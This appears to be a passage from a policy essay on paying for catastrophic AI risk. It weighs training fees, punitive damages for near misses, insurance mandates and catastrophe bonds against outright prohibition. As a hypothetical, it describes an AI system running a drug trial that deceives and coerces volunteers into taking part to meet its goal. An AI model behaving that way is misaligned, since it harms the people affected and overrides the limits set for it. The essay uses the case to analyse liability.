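Weil told AXRP that a tax suits carbon emissions better than AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whereas two models of the same size can differ greatly in risk. If officials could measure that risk before release, Weil argues, they could decide whether to allow the model instead of taxing it. This argument goes slightly too far, since a rough estimate might justify a charge without justifying a ban. But a fee on training is especially hard to set accurately, because nobody has tested the model yet.

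The revenue could at least pay for safety research. Trout would use quadratic financing, in which the government adds more money when more developers support a project. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $10m each, the government would add $200m, but it would add nothing to a single contribution of $50m. The government would have to stop developers from trading support for one another's weak projects.

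### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would instead collect the money after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. Courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victims lost, to cover the risk of catastrophe the developer had taken. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A few hundred fall ill and sue. The developer would owe them compensation, plus a sum for the risk that a system that behaves this way would cause a catastrophe.

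Suppose a developer takes a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $16tn disaster, an expected harm of $1.6bn a year. If related near misses happen on average once every ten years, punitive damages for each would have to be $16bn to cover that expected harm. A developer with $20bn could just about pay. If near misses happened only once a century, the damages would have to be $160bn, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

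Weil thinks a few near misses would be enough, and that in principle none has to happen as long as developers expect to pay for them. But Weil accepts that some catastrophes may come without near misses, and that other policies are needed for those. Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil's formula would therefore give the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, though a court would have to work out which accidents those are.

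Trout doubts the scheme would work. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, require a change across all of tort law, and possibly violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable near misses might be hard to find. Courts would estimate each near miss's connection to larger risks case by case, without all the available information, and their estimates would vary widely. The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety measures.

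The legal objection is serious, and Weil largely accepts it. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those awards can exceed compensation. If the drug trial did $50m of harm, a punitive award of $16bn would be 320 times the harm. Weil thinks that judges are unlikely to make the change themselves, but that a state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement and warn developers in advance.

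Weil is less worried about inconsistent juries because developers would respond to the average award, but this holds only if they can pay every award in full. If half of juries awarded $1.6bn and half $30.4bn, the average would be the correct $16bn. But a developer with $20bn would pay an average of only $10.8bn, because it would go bankrupt before paying the larger awards in full. Unpredictable awards would also make insurers more reluctant to sell cover. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, whereas Weil wants to expand them.

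### A price or a prohibition?

All these schemes put a price on risk, but that price may be meaningless for the largest risks. US regulators value a life at about $10m, according to the AXRP interview. On that basis, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000tn, even ignoring future generations. The fee would be $0.8bn for a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction, $80bn for a 1 in 1 million chance, and $8tn for a 1 in 10,000 chance.

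Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart, yet they produce fees ranging from one that a leading developer could easily pay to one that no company could. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. If a single training run accounted for a thousandth of that risk, its fee would be $4tn. An official choosing the probability would in practice be deciding whether the run could go ahead, so the law might as well have officials make that decision directly.

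A price also lets anyone who can afford it take the risk. Anthropic has enough cash to pay $80bn for a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but the payment wouldn't compensate the people who died or give them any say. A government that set a pollution tax too low could raise it the following year, but it couldn't correct the price of extinction risk after an extinction.

These are good reasons to require permission before a developer trains or releases the most dangerous models, to limit how it may use them, or to halt work until it can show that the risk is low enough. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan makes a more modest proposal for a different reason. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that no change to the liability rules could adequately fix this, so officials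 or neutral experts should have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce those risks beforehand.

The main argument against prohibition is that governments may not know what to prohibit. Weil doubts that Congress could write rules that reliably make AI safe, and thinks a ban on models above a certain level of capability would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide. Weil would rather have a regulator set how much insurance each model needs, based on the worst harm it could do, and let the developer release the model if an insurer will cover it.

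That could work for a $2bn risk. For a risk of extinction, demanding full cover would in effect ban the model, and accepting less would allow it. Weil also concedes that if a model looked safe on all the available evidence and then proved deadly, only an outright ban would have helped. A ban is hard to enforce abroad, which is a reason to seek international agreement. Fees have the same problem, since a developer could avoid a national fee by training its models elsewhere.

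A funding rule could make it harder to impose limits later. AI Frontiers compares its proposal for compulsory catastrophe bonds with the liability requirements for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. But a nuclear operator needs a licence from a safety regulator as well as insurance. If AI developers had to post money before any such licence existed, officials and the public might treat the bond as permission. A developer paying $0.8bn a year to hold its funds would argue that it had met its obligations. Compliance can easily become a defence. The Illinois bill, for example, would excuse negligent developers from liability if they followed their own safety protocols.

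The law should say that posting funds gives a developer neither permission to release a model nor a defence in court. Officials should decide whether the model is safe enough to release before they set the required amount, and they should be able to stop its use later even if the developer has posted the full amount.
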